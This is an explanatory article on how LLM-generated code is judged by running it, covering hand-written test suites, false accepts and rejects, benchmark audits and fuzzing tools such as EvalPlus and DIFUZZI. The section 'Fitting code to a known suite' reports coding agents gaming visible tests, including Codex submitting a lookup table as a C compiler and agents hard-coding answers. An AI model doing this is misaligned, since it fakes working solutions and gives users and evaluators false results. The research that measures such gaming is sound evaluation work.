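# Test suites and fuzzing as judges of whether LLM-generated code is correct

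## How code is judged by running it

Large language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and the usual way to judge whether a program is correct is to run it on some inputs and check the outputs. Test suites and fuzzing are two ways of doing this. Comparing the program's text with a known good solution is a poor method, because two programs that look nothing alike can behave identically. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested BLEU, a measure of textual overlap borrowed from machine translation, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. A proof of correctness would cover every possible input, but it needs a formal statement of what the program should do, which most tasks lack.

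Test suites and fuzzing both start from a task description, typically a few lines of text with a function's name, its parameters and an example or two. The program the model writes in response is the candidate program. Most tasks also come with a reference solution, a program that people trust to be correct. A test case is an input paired with the expected output, or with a check on the output if several answers are acceptable. The evaluator runs the candidate on every test case. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, use a typical rule, which counts the candidate as correct only if every output matches the expected one within a time limit. The limit for each test is 200 milliseconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer.

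A test suite is a fixed set of test cases. In a hand-written suite, people choose the inputs and usually work out the expected outputs too. In fuzzing, a program called a generator produces the inputs, often thousands of them, without expected outputs. Testers therefore need another way to decide whether an output is right, which they call an oracle. For generated code, the oracle is usually a reference solution. In this technique, known as differential testing, the evaluator runs the candidate and the reference on the same input and counts any disagreement against the candidate.

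In practice, fixed test suites and fuzzing overlap. HumanEval, the benchmark of 164 Python problems that Chen and colleagues published, has a hand-written suite for each problem, but Liu and colleagues point out that four of those suites contain a loop that checks the candidate on about a hundred random inputs. One of the four is for adding two numbers. Generated inputs saved together with their outputs also form a fixed test suite, though not a hand-written one.

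### A worked example: HumanEval problem 58

The task in problem 58 is to "return sorted unique common elements for two lists". In 2023 ChatGPT produced the following solution, which appears in full in the conference slides of Liu and colleagues (here with a shorter variable name and added comments):

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    elems = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))  # shared elements, once each
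    elems.sort()                                 # ascending order
    return list(set(elems))                      # order no longer guaranteed
```

The first two lines of the body already produce the required sorted list. The last line then converts that list to a Python set, which has no duplicates and no guaranteed order, and back to a list. The program passes all of the original tests, but given [6, 8, 1] as both lists, it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

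It passes the tests, even though a set has no order, because of how CPython, the standard implementation of Python, stores sets. CPython keeps the elements in a table of numbered slots, and one of its header files fixes the smallest table at eight slots. Each element has a hash code, a whole number computed from its value. According to Hettinger's *set object implementation*, CPython first tries the slot whose number is the hash code modulo the table size, which for the smallest table is the remainder after division by eight. An ordinary non-negative integer is its own hash code, so the integers 0 to 7 go into the slots with the same numbers. Since CPython reads a set out from slot 0 upwards, a handful of integers in this range come out in ascending order even if the code never sorts them. The number 8 leaves a remainder of 0, so it goes into slot 0 and comes out ahead of 1 and 6.

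The four original tests, which a copy of the benchmark on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face includes, all fall on the lucky side:

| Expected output | Slots the elements occupy | Candidate's output |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 5, 653] | 1, 5, 6 | [1, 5, 653] |
| [2, 3] | 2, 3 | [2, 3] |
| [2, 3, 4] | 2, 3, 4 | [2, 3, 4] |
| [] | none | [] |
| [1, 6, 8] (generated input) | 1, 6, 0 | [8, 1, 6] |

The element 653 nearly exposed the fault. Its remainder is 5, but the element 5 already occupies that slot, so CPython uses the higher digits of the hash code to compute another, which happened to be slot 6. Slot 7 would also have kept the order. If the result had been 0, 2, 3 or 4, the test would have failed and the program would not have counted as correct. The number 8 occurs in three of the four tests, but only in the first list, so it is never a common element.

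Longer inputs might not have helped. When a fifth element enters an eight-slot table, Hettinger's code moves everything to a 32-slot table, where 8 has its own slot after the one for 7. If the common elements are 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, the faulty program therefore returns them in the correct order.

### False accepts and false rejects

Whatever the method, a judge of programs sorts them into two groups, and it can go wrong in two ways. A false accept is a wrong program that it judges correct, as the original tests did with ChatGPT's function. A false reject is a correct program that it judges wrong. Two shares describe how good the judge is:

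share of correct programs accepted = (correct programs accepted) / (all correct programs)

share of wrong programs rejected = (wrong programs rejected) / (all wrong programs)

*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming-contest problems from ByteDance and M-A-P, explicitly treats a test suite as a binary classifier and reports these two figures as the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The true negative rate is also the suite's detection rate. Subtracting each rate from one gives the false reject rate and the false accept rate, respectively. Both figures are necessary because a judge that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100%, and a judge that rejects everything has a true negative rate of 100%.

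The statistical term "false positive" can refer to opposite errors. If "positive" means a correct program, a false positive is a wrong program that passed. But when Liu and colleagues write about false positives in differential testing, "positive" means a reported disagreement, so a false positive counts against a correct program. The terms "false accept" and "false reject" avoid this ambiguity.

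The chance that an accepted program is correct depends on how many of the candidates were correct to begin with, as well as on the shares of correct programs accepted and wrong programs rejected. Suppose a judge accepts every correct program and rejects 80% of the wrong ones. If 90 of 100 candidates are correct, it accepts 92 programs, 2 of them wrong. If only 10 are correct, it accepts 28, 18 of them wrong. A suite that is a decent filter for a strong model's code can therefore be a very bad one for a weak model's.

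Measuring the shares requires a collection of programs that already have trustworthy labels. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used 1.72 million contest submissions with pass/fail labels. The figures hold for that collection, but a suite that rejects every wrong program in it may still accept a wrong program from outside it.

Wang and colleagues trace the two errors to different defects in the tests. Tests that miss awkward cases, or are too small to expose a slow program, lead to false accepts. Tests with inputs that the task does not allow can lead to either error. For example, one task asks for the points of a directed graph in an order that respects its arrows. The task rules out graphs with a cycle, for which no such order exists. If a test contains one anyway, a correct program may crash, loop or print something that differs from the expected output. The remedy is a validator,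 a program that discards inputs that violate the task's constraints.

Fuzzing results also depend on a wrong program's failure probability, which is the chance that one input drawn from a given generator makes it fail. This probability depends on both the program and the generator. For problem 58, suppose a generator picks two different whole numbers from 0 to 7 and passes the pair as both lists. ChatGPT's function never fails on these inputs, so its failure probability is zero and no number of them would reveal the fault. If the generator instead picks from 0 to 15, with all 120 pairs equally likely, pairs that lie wholly below 8 or wholly from 8 up still come out in order. Of the 64 mixed pairs, 28 fail because the larger number has the smaller remainder on division by 8. Another 3 (3 with 11, 5 with 13, 7 with 15) fail because the two numbers collide and the larger one's second-choice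 slot comes earlier in the table. In total, 31 of the 120 pairs fail, a failure probability of about 26%.

### Four meanings of "coverage"

People often defend a set of tests by its coverage, and the word has at least four meanings in this literature.

The oldest meaning of "coverage" is the amount of code executed. Liu and colleagues measure this as branch coverage, the share of a program's decision outcomes (each "if" going one way or the other) that the tests execute. A second meaning is the part of the input space explored, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues mean when they criticize randomly altered inputs for "limited coverage" of corner cases. *AetherCode* uses the word in a third sense, faults detected, and describes the share of wrong programs rejected as a measure of the tests' coverage. The fourth meaning is requirements checked, or whether each thing the task demands has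 a test that a program would fail by ignoring it. Chen and colleagues come close to this meaning when they justify judging code with tests by citing test-driven development, in which programmers turn requirements into test cases before they write any code.

Tests can execute all of a program's code and still miss a fault. ChatGPT's function contains no "if" and no loop, so any one test executes all of it. The reference solution checks whether an element of one list equals an element of the other, and the first original test alone produces both outcomes. The four tests therefore execute 100% of the code in either program, but they miss the fault.

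A test suite can miss part of a requirement that it seems to cover. The description requires the result to be sorted, unique and common to both lists. The original tests seem to check all three, including uniqueness, since one of them has the number 5 twice in its second list. But no test repeats a number in the first list. A program that walks through the first list, keeps whatever also occurs in the second, and sorts the result would therefore pass all four tests. Given [5, 5] and [5], it would wrongly return [5, 5], a mistake that has nothing to do with Python's inner workings.

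A test that catches a known fault can still miss others. The generated input that uses [6, 8, 1] for both lists exposes ChatGPT's mistake. But a program that ignores the second list and returns the first one sorted would pass this test, because every element is common when the lists are identical. A claim of "high coverage" is therefore informative only if it specifies what is covered.

### Benchmarks and their scores

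A benchmark is a collection of tasks with a judge attached, and its score summarises many verdicts. The standard score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs sampled from a model solves a problem. Chen and colleagues sample n programs per problem (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass the tests, and average the following over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a:

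pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. Since c counts every program that passed the tests, false accepts raise the score, and each one can raise it more when k is larger. If all 200 of a model's programs for a problem are wrong but one passes the tests, the problem contributes 0.005 to pass@1 and 0.5 to pass@100.

Six benchmarks supply most of the evidence on how well such judging works. The problem counts for the contest collections come from the comparisons by *AetherCode* and Wang and colleagues.

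- HumanEval (2021): 164 hand-written Python problems, each a single function, with 7.7 tests per problem on average by Chen and colleagues' count.
- MBPP: 974 short Python problems written by crowd workers, with three tests each.
- APPS: 10,000 problems from Codeforces, AtCoder and similar sites, with tests collected from the web.
- CodeContests: 13,610 contest problems for training and 165 for evaluation, with many test inputs made by altering existing ones.
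- LiveCodeBench: 1,055 problems, mainly from LeetCode and AtCoder, in a collection that its maintainers keep updating.
- SWE-bench: real issues from GitHub, each with the code base it concerns, where the candidate is a change to that code base and tests judge the result.

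## Hand-written test suites

The people who built HumanEval wrote the four tests for problem 58. Other benchmarks take their tests from crowd workers, contest setters or software developers. Each group writes tests for its own purpose, which affects what the tests check.

### Where the tests come from

Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because they train their models on a large part of GitHub, where solutions to published exercises are easy to find. More than ten public repositories held solutions to Codeforces problems, for example. This was a reason to write new problems, but it has no bearing on how demanding the tests should be. The number of tests per problem varies widely around the average of 7.7, and at least one problem has a single test. Liu and colleagues get an average of 9.6 when they count each random input in the four suites that use them, and 7.3 when they exclude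 those suites.

MBPP's tests come from crowd workers with a basic knowledge of Python. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, asked each worker for a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three test cases that the function passes. The same worker wrote the solution and its tests, so both reflect one person's idea of what could go wrong.

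Contest setters have more reason to be suspicious of the programs they test, since their tests must reject wrong and slow submissions from many competitors. *Codehacks* (2025) describes how Codeforces contestants can also "hack" a rival's submission by finding an input that breaks it. A contestant earns points for a successful hack and loses points for a failed one. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) collected problems and tests from such sites, and the evaluation half of APPS averages 21.2 tests per problem.

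A benchmark built this way includes only the tests that the site publishes. Codeforces truncates tests longer than about 400 characters, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022). *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) had only the problem statements and sample tests to start from for 41 Codeforces problems from spring 2026.

Developers who fix a bug often add tests that fail without the fix. SWE-bench relies on such tests, which mostly check the behaviour that the fix changed.

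### What a person adds

A person writing a test by hand works out the expected output from what the task means, without running any program. For example, they might work out that the common elements of two lists are [2, 3]. If the expected outputs come from a reference solution instead, they will include any mistakes that solution makes. A hand-computed output can reveal such a mistake by contradicting the reference.

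People can also pick inputs that a random generator would seldom produce. One MBPP task asks whether a number is a Woodall number, a number of the form n × 2ⁿ − 1. Only seven numbers up to 1,000 qualify: 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and 895. The crowd worker's three tests check that the function returns "true" for 383 and "false" for 254 and 200, so a function that always returns "false" fails the first test. A generator that chose whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 at random would pick a Woodall number 0.7% of the time. A hundred picks would include none of the seven about half the time, and the function that always returns "false" would then pass.

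*AetherCode* provides evidence that hand-written tests aimed at specific mistakes are still useful after automatic generation. Its generated tests missed some known wrong solutions, so contest experts, most with Codeforces ratings above 2000, wrote more tests to break those programs. The experts could see the wrong programs, but people writing a new benchmark usually have to guess what mistakes a model will make.

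### Too few inputs, and inputs too alike

Some APPS problems have far fewer tests than the average. According to the figures Hendrycks and colleagues use, 890 of the 5,000 evaluation problems have two tests and 765 have three, together a third of the total. Some of these problems ask only for YES or NO, so a program that answers at random passes two such tests one time in four.

To see how much this mattered, Hendrycks and colleagues read the accepted programs themselves. GPT-Neo 2.7B, an early open model, had passed 12 of the problems with two tests, but 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. It had passed 6 of the problems with three tests, and 1 of those programs was wrong. The researchers put the false positive rate for two tests below 1% because they divided the 8 by all 886 wrong programs, including the 878 that the tests had rejected. That is a legitimate false accept rate, but the share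 of accepted programs that were wrong, 8 of 12, is more informative for a model that was nearly always wrong.

More tests do not help if they all exercise the same behaviour. MBPP's task 11 asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Its tests remove "l" from "hello", "a" from "abcda" and "P" from "PHP". In each string the character occurs exactly twice, so deleting every occurrence also gives the right answer. Austin and colleagues found that all the solutions they had sampled from their best model deleted every occurrence and passed. Those solutions fail an extra test they wrote, which removes "l" from "hellolloll" and expects "helollol".

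Austin and colleagues then wrote similarly adversarial tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of them under the original tests, and 29 still counted as solved under the new ones, a drop of 12%. This probably understates the share of accepted programs that were wrong, because the model had 80 attempts at each problem and a problem still counted as solved if any one attempt passed the new tests.

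In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had models rewrite existing programs and used fuzzing to find the rewrites that changed the program's behaviour. The APPS test suites missed slightly more of these faulty rewrites than the MBPP suites, despite having seven times as many tests. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many APPS tests follow similar paths through the code. But APPS programs are also longer and more complex, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of test quality.

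### Wrong answer keys

Benchmark authors make programming mistakes too. Liu and colleagues wrote their own solutions to all 164 HumanEval problems, compared them with the original reference solutions, and found defects in 18 (11%) of the originals. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow on reasonably sized inputs.

Problem 124, which asks whether a date is valid, is one of the ten. The reference solution has a line meant to reject impossible days in the four months that have 30 days. The first line below is the original condition, the second shows how Python groups it, and the third is what the author meant:

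```python
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30     # as written
(month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1) or day > 30   # as Python reads it
month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and (day < 1 or day > 30)   # as intended
```

Python applies "and" before "or", just as arithmetic applies multiplication before addition. For the input 12-31-1999, the part in brackets on the second line is false, because December is not in the list. But 31 is greater than 30, so the whole condition is true and the function rejects a valid date. It rejects the 31st of the other six 31-day months for the same reason.

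None of the original tests exposes this fault, so none of them can include a valid date on the 31st. That gap is surprising, since people are supposed to be good at choosing boundary cases like the last day of a month. The fault does little harm when the tests only compare candidates with hand-computed outputs, because a correct candidate still passes. It becomes serious when the reference solution produces the expected outputs for generated inputs, because every correct program would then be marked wrong on the 31st. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced all the reference solutions before they began fuzzing.

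Tests can also reject correct programs. When Austin and colleagues reviewed part of MBPP by hand, they edited the tests for 30 of the 100 problems they used for a comparison. Some edits only tidied up an odd function signature. Others removed errors, such as tests that required floating-point numbers to be exactly equal, or a list to be in a particular order when order did not matter.

### The AlphaCode audit of 2022

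Li and colleagues made the best-known early estimate of how many accepted programs are wrong. They were building AlphaCode, a system for contest problems, and needed to know whether its scores were reliable. For each benchmark, they randomly picked 50 problems that their one-billion-parameter model had "solved" and examined one accepted program per problem by hand. They looked for wrong programs and, where the task had a time limit, for correct programs that were too slow.

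| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Programs sampled per problem | Accepted but wrong | Accepted but wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 200 | 30% | not applicable |
| APPS | 20.99 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

These percentages, like the 8 out of 12 for APPS, are the share of accepted programs that were wrong. They depend on the model and on how many programs it wrote, so the 30% for HumanEval does not apply to a strong model that makes one attempt. The samples are also small. The 4% is two wrong programs out of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

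Even so, the fall from 62% to 4% is far too large to be chance. Li and colleagues made two changes to achieve it. First, they created new inputs from existing ones by flipping bits in binary inputs, swapping or changing characters in strings, and randomly raising or lowering integers. They ran 30 correct solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They stopped at 200 new tests or 10 hours of processor time per problem. Second, they dropped any evaluation problem that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same expected output, so that a program could no longer pass by always printing YES. Because the audit measured both changes together, it does not show how much each contributed.

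Even in the final version, 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow. The alterations make small changes to existing inputs, and the longest inputs were missing from the start because Codeforces does not show them in full.

Agreement among 30 solutions was also a weak check on whether an input was valid. Wang and colleagues later ran validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests and found that only 67.1% satisfied their problems' constraints.

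### Fitting code to a known suite

Anyone who can see a fixed suite can pass it without solving the task, by writing a program that stores the expected output for each input. In 2021, Austin and colleagues included each problem's three tests in the prompt, and for a task about Woodall numbers the model wrote a function that returns "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else. They judged such cases to be rare. The model solved only three more problems when it was shown all three tests instead of one, so it was not generally copying answers from the tests.

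Coding agents have more opportunity to game the tests because they can edit files and run the tests repeatedly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests and kept a second set of tests hidden. When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran an existing compiler on the visible test programs, stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, and submitted the table as its own compiler. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the lookup table because it kept whichever program scored highest on the visible tests.

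Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the difference between visible and hidden scores to the hidden tests combining features that the visible tests check one at a time. In one database task, an agent's code passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because features that worked alone failed together. A gap between the two scores is therefore not in itself a sign of special-casing.

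*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) looked directly for hard-coded answers in agents' solutions to 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code hard-coded answers in 2.1% of cases, Codex in 0.7% and Gemini CLI in none. The other nine problems had defective tests, which either accepted only one of several valid outputs or used inputs that the task rules out. On those, Claude Code hard-coded answers in three cases, Codex in four and Gemini CLI in two. Nine problems are very few, but the rate may be higher because an honest solution has almost no chance of passing when the tests accept only one arbitrarily chosen output among the valid ones.

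Training on a weak suite does not necessarily teach a model to exploit it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred generated ones. Wrong programs kept passing the original tests, but their share did not grow over 400 training steps, and the two copies ended 0.2 percentage points apart on new tasks. Results may differ for larger models or longer training.

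Hiding part of the suite is only a partial defence. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem, but three flawed solutions from Claude Code passed those too, because the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. If a generator produces the inputs after the program is finished, the program cannot have them in a lookup table. The fake C compiler would fail on practically any new C program.

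Fresh inputs still expose an error only if the program gives the wrong answer for them. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, searches a program for values that also occur in the tests and then changes the special-cased input slightly. For the Woodall function, changing 383 to 382 or 384 does not expose the error, because "false" is the right answer for both. Between 1 and 1,000, the function is wrong only on the other six Woodall numbers, so an input picked at random from that range has a 0.6% chance of exposing the error.

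## Generating test inputs automatically

How a generator chooses inputs affects how likely they are to expose a wrong program. It must produce only inputs that the task allows, including unusual ones. Generators differ mainly in whether they start from a description of the input format, a few known inputs, feedback from running the program, or a language model's interpretation of the task. Many tools combine several of these.

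### Random generation from a type or grammar

The simplest generator needs only the types of the function's parameters. The function in Problem 58 takes two lists of whole numbers, so the generator picks a random length for each list and fills it with random numbers. A generator for structured text, such as formulas or programs, works from a grammar, which is a set of rules for building well-formed text. Suppose a grammar defines an expression as a number, or as the sum or product of two expressions. The generator picks one of these three options at random, does the same for each expression within it, and stops when only numbers are left.

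A generator that applies grammar rules at random may never finish an expression. Suppose it has three equally likely rules, one that ends the expression and two that form a sum or a product of two further expressions. A sum or product is finished only when both its parts are, so the chance q that an expression is ever finished satisfies q = 1/3 + (2/3)q². The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller is correct, so half of all attempts would grow forever. Generators therefore limit nesting depth. The type-driven generator in *package p4spectec*, an OCaml toolkit for the network-programming language P4, draws a limit from 1 to 4 at random and gives up on a value that would exceed it.

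Random generation is fast and needs no examples, but types contain little information about which inputs matter. ChatGPT's function for problem 58 can fail only if the two lists share at least two elements. If each list consists of five different numbers chosen at random from 1 to 1,000, only about one pair of lists in 5,000 does, so a thousand such pairs have an 18% chance of including one that could expose the bug.

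Some tasks also restrict their inputs in ways that a type does not express. For example, if a function expects a palindrome, a random string of ten lowercase letters is one only about once in 12 million attempts.

### Inputs that the task does not allow

A generator that ignores such restrictions produces disagreements that don't indicate a bug. For example, binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by checking the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the number. A list with an even number of elements has two middle ones, and one correct program might check the left one while another checks the right. If the list is unsorted, the two programs may discard different halves, and only one may find the number.

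When searching for 1 in the unsorted list [2, 1], the "left" program checks 2 first, then looks only at earlier positions and reports that 1 is missing. The "right" program finds 1 on its first check. When searching for 5 in [5, 5], the two programs return different positions. Both programs are correct for any sorted list without repeats, but if one is the reference, either disagreement counts as an error in the other.

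Such false rejects can be common. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran human submissions to 7,538 contest problems against several existing collections of tests. The CodeContests tests accepted 7.7% of the wrong submissions but rejected 46.3% of the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues say that invalid inputs often cause high false reject rates, which fits the earlier finding that a third of the generated inputs in CodeContests broke their problems' rules.

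Contracts and validators are two common ways to filter out invalid inputs. A contract is a condition written into the function, such as a line that stops the program unless n is greater than 0. Liu and colleagues wrote contracts by hand for 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Contracts can also go into the prompt to specify which inputs the generated code should handle. A validator is a separate program that checks the input, which is more convenient when the input is a long block of text.

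Language models now write many of the validators. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives a model the task description and a trusted solution, and prompts it to write a function that returns true if an input meets every constraint and false otherwise.

A validator can be wrong too, so Zhou and colleagues have a model write three, along with 40 labelled inputs to test them on. Ten of the inputs are valid, and the other 30 break a rule but would become valid with a small change. They keep the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. With a strong model, this selection step made little difference. Removing it raised the false reject rate from 1.2% to 1.3%, well within the margin of error. The step also cannot catch a misreading of the task that affects both the validators and the labels, since the same model writes both.

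### Mutation of known inputs: the EvalPlus loop

A generator can make small changes to valid inputs, called seeds, instead of building each input from scratch. EvalPlus, the tool that Liu and colleagues built to extend HumanEval's tests, gets its seeds from ChatGPT and then changes them with ordinary code.

ChatGPT sees the reference solution, a few of the original test inputs, and an instruction to produce more inputs that are, for example, difficult or cover corner cases. Because it can read the code and the examples, it can satisfy conditions such as "must be a palindrome" that defeat a random generator. It is too slow and expensive to write thousands of inputs, however, so EvalPlus asks for only about 30 per task, using three different prompts. The loop then runs as follows:

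1. Put the valid seeds into a pool, together with the benchmark's original inputs.
2. Pick an input from the pool at random.
3. Change it according to its data type.
4. Check the result against the task's contract, and discard it if it fails.
5. Add it to the pool and return to step 2, until there are 1,000 new inputs or an hour has passed.

The changes in step 3 follow fixed rules:

| Data type | Possible changes |
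|---|---|
| Whole or decimal number | Add or subtract 1 |
| True/false value | Replace with a random true/false value |
| String | Remove or repeat part of it, or replace a part with a changed version |
| List | Remove or repeat an item, or insert or substitute a changed version of an item |
| Tuple or set | Treat as a list, then convert back |
| Dictionary | Remove an entry, change its value, or insert an entry with a changed key and value |
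| None (Python's empty value) | Leave as it is |

The rules apply at every level, so a list of strings can lose a string or have one altered. EvalPlus also collects fragments of data it has already seen and reuses them in later changes, which helps it satisfy conditions the rules do not account for.

In problem 58, reusing a fragment can expose ChatGPT's mistake in a single step. One of the original tests has the number 8 in the first list but not in the second. Inserting the 8 into the second list gives:

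```
common([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4])      returns [2, 3, 4]       correct
common([4, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2, 4, 8])   returns [8, 2, 3, 4]    wrong
```

Four elements still fit into Python's smallest table, where 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of the others. Without reusing fragments, the loop would need four steps to add the 8. It would insert a 5 (the existing 4 plus 1), then raise it to 6, 7 and 8. None of the first three steps changes the output, and each step after the first is possible only if the loop happens to pick that particular input from a growing pool.

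The weakness of mutation is that it stays close to the seeds. If every input in the pool is equally likely to be picked and each pick leads to one valid change, then when a pool has grown from 30 inputs to 1,030, its inputs are on average only about 3.5 changes away from their seeds. (When the nth input joins the pool, the average rises by 1/n, and 1/31 + 1/32 + ... + 1/1,030 is about 3.5.) Aside from reused fragments, a number therefore rarely moves more than a few units, and large or peculiar values have to come from the seeds. For example, the loop would practically never get from the Woodall number 383 to the next one, 895, which is 512 steps away.

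Liu and colleagues called the extended benchmark HumanEval+. It has an average of 764 tests per task and a median of 982.5, but at least one task has only 12, perhaps because it has far fewer than a thousand possible inputs.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

EvalPlus picks inputs from its pool without regard to what they did when the program ran, whereas a coverage-guided fuzzer adds instructions to the program to record which branches each input executes. If a changed input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it for further changes. Otherwise, it usually discards it. Testers call this grey-box fuzzing because it uses more information about the code than black-box fuzzing, which uses none, but does not analyse the code in full, as white-box methods do.

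Coverage feedback can greatly reduce the number of inputs a fuzzer has to try. Suppose some code runs only if the input begins with four particular bytes, and the program checks them one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random generation would need an average of 4.3 billion attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the bytes one by one, because each correct byte leads to a new branch. If it changes one of the four bytes to a random value on each attempt, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next byte right, so finding all four takes about 4,100 attempts. This advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes in a single step, because a partly correct input then reaches no new branch.

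ChatGPT's function for problem 58 offers even less guidance, since every input gives the same coverage. The reference solution helps a little because finding a shared element reaches a new branch, but no branch indicates progress towards elements in the wrong order.

*Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WEDGE, a tool that searches for inputs that make a program slow. A language model compares a fast run with a slow one and writes conditions that seem to cause the slowness, such as a list in descending order for some versions of the sorting method quicksort. WEDGE inserts these conditions into the program as extra "if" statements, so meeting one counts as new coverage for the fuzzer. The same method could in principle guide a fuzzer towards wrong outputs, but someone would have to guess the kind of mistake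 first.

Many fuzzers also work on raw bytes, which makes invalid inputs a serious problem. The digit 7, stored as text, has eight bits, and flipping a single bit produces something other than a digit in five of the eight cases. Yang and colleagues expected the standard mutations in the fuzzer AFL++ to produce mostly invalid inputs for contest problems, so they had a model write replacements that respect each problem's input format. Some invalid inputs still got through, and WEDGE filters them out with a validator that is also written by a model.

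### Generators written by a language model

A language model can write a generator instead of the test inputs themselves. One short program then supplies unlimited inputs and avoids the mistakes that models make when they write out long inputs directly. In *rStar-Coder* (2025), GPT-4o writes a validator and a generator with adjustable size settings for each contest problem. *SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) has a model read the numerical limits from the task description and favour inputs that stress the program, such as those that cause the deepest recursion or use the most memory.

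*DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, October 2026) combines a generator of this kind with coverage-guided differential fuzzing. It automates, for Python and Java, steps that previously took a lot of manual work for each set of tasks. In their earlier study of rewritten programs, Dristi and Dwyer used input constraints that GPT-4 had inferred and people had checked, and they ran 1,000 inputs for each whole program and 2,000 for each single function.

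The user supplies a reference solution, one or more candidates, at least one example input and, optionally, a task description. A language model then writes a function that turns any sequence of bytes into a valid input. For binary search, a simplified version might look like this:

```python
def generate(data):                                # raw bytes, each from 0 to 255
    numbers = sorted(set(data[2:]))                # no repeats, ascending order
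    if numbers and data[0] % 2 == 0:
        target = numbers[data[1] % len(numbers)]   # a number from the list
    else:
        target = data[1]                           # any number, often not in the list
    return numbers, target
```

The fuzzer can now flip any bit, and the list will still be sorted and have no duplicates. The generator that Dristi and Dwyer show for this task also takes the target sometimes from the list and sometimes from elsewhere, so the tests cover both successful and failed searches.

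DIFUZZI puts the generator through three automatic checks before using it:

- Structure: the code compiles and contains a function with the required name and form.
- Robustness: the function turns each of 100 random byte sequences into an input without crashing or running out of time.
- Validity: the reference solution finishes normally on each of those inputs within the time limit.

The function above would fail the robustness check if one of the sequences had fewer than two bytes. When a check fails, DIFUZZI sends the error messages and failing examples back to the model for a repair. If no version passes within three attempts, it stops without giving a verdict. Once a generator passes, DIFUZZI uses it to test all candidates for the same task.

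The fuzzer then runs both the reference and the candidate on each input and compares their return values or printed output. It tracks new branches in both programs but not in the generator, so that it doesn't keep inputs only because they reach new generator code. By default, it stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. DIFUZZI reports the share of inputs on which the two programs behaved the same, including those on which both failed. It treats the programs as equivalent only if that share is 100%.

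Dristi and Dwyer tried DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of programs from five benchmarks, using the model Kimi K2.5 to write the generators. On average, the inputs covered 96% of the branches in the Python references and 99% in the Java ones. Of about 459,000 inputs, only 8 made a reference solution fail.

The second result is weaker evidence of validity than it seems. Given an unsorted list, a binary search returns a meaningless answer without crashing, so DIFUZZI would count the list as valid. The 8 failures are therefore a lower bound on the number of invalid inputs, and finding the true number would require checking the inputs against the task's rules. The coverage figures show that the inputs varied enough to exercise nearly all of the reference code, but DIFUZZI still missed 8% of the wrong programs that a person or a model had written.

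### Property-based testing

Property-based testing tools let a programmer describe the allowed inputs and state something that should be true of every output. The best-known one for Python is Hypothesis. It comes with building blocks for numbers, strings, lists and other types, which the programmer combines into a generator. A test for problem 58 could look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

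numbers = st.lists(st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=15))

@given(numbers, numbers)
def test_ascending(l1, l2):
    result = common(l1, l2)
    assert all(a < b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
```

The last line checks that the result is sorted and has no repeats by requiring each element to be larger than the one before. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. When one fails, it shortens lists and reduces numbers to look for a simpler input that still fails. For ChatGPT's function, the simplest failing input is [1, 8] for both lists, which makes the cause much easier to see than two lists of twenty numbers would.

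The programmer can restrict the generated inputs by filtering out invalid ones or by constructing only valid ones. Filtering random strings for palindromes would discard nearly all of them, and Hypothesis reports an error when a filter rejects too many inputs. Generating half of the string and adding its mirror image produces a palindrome every time.

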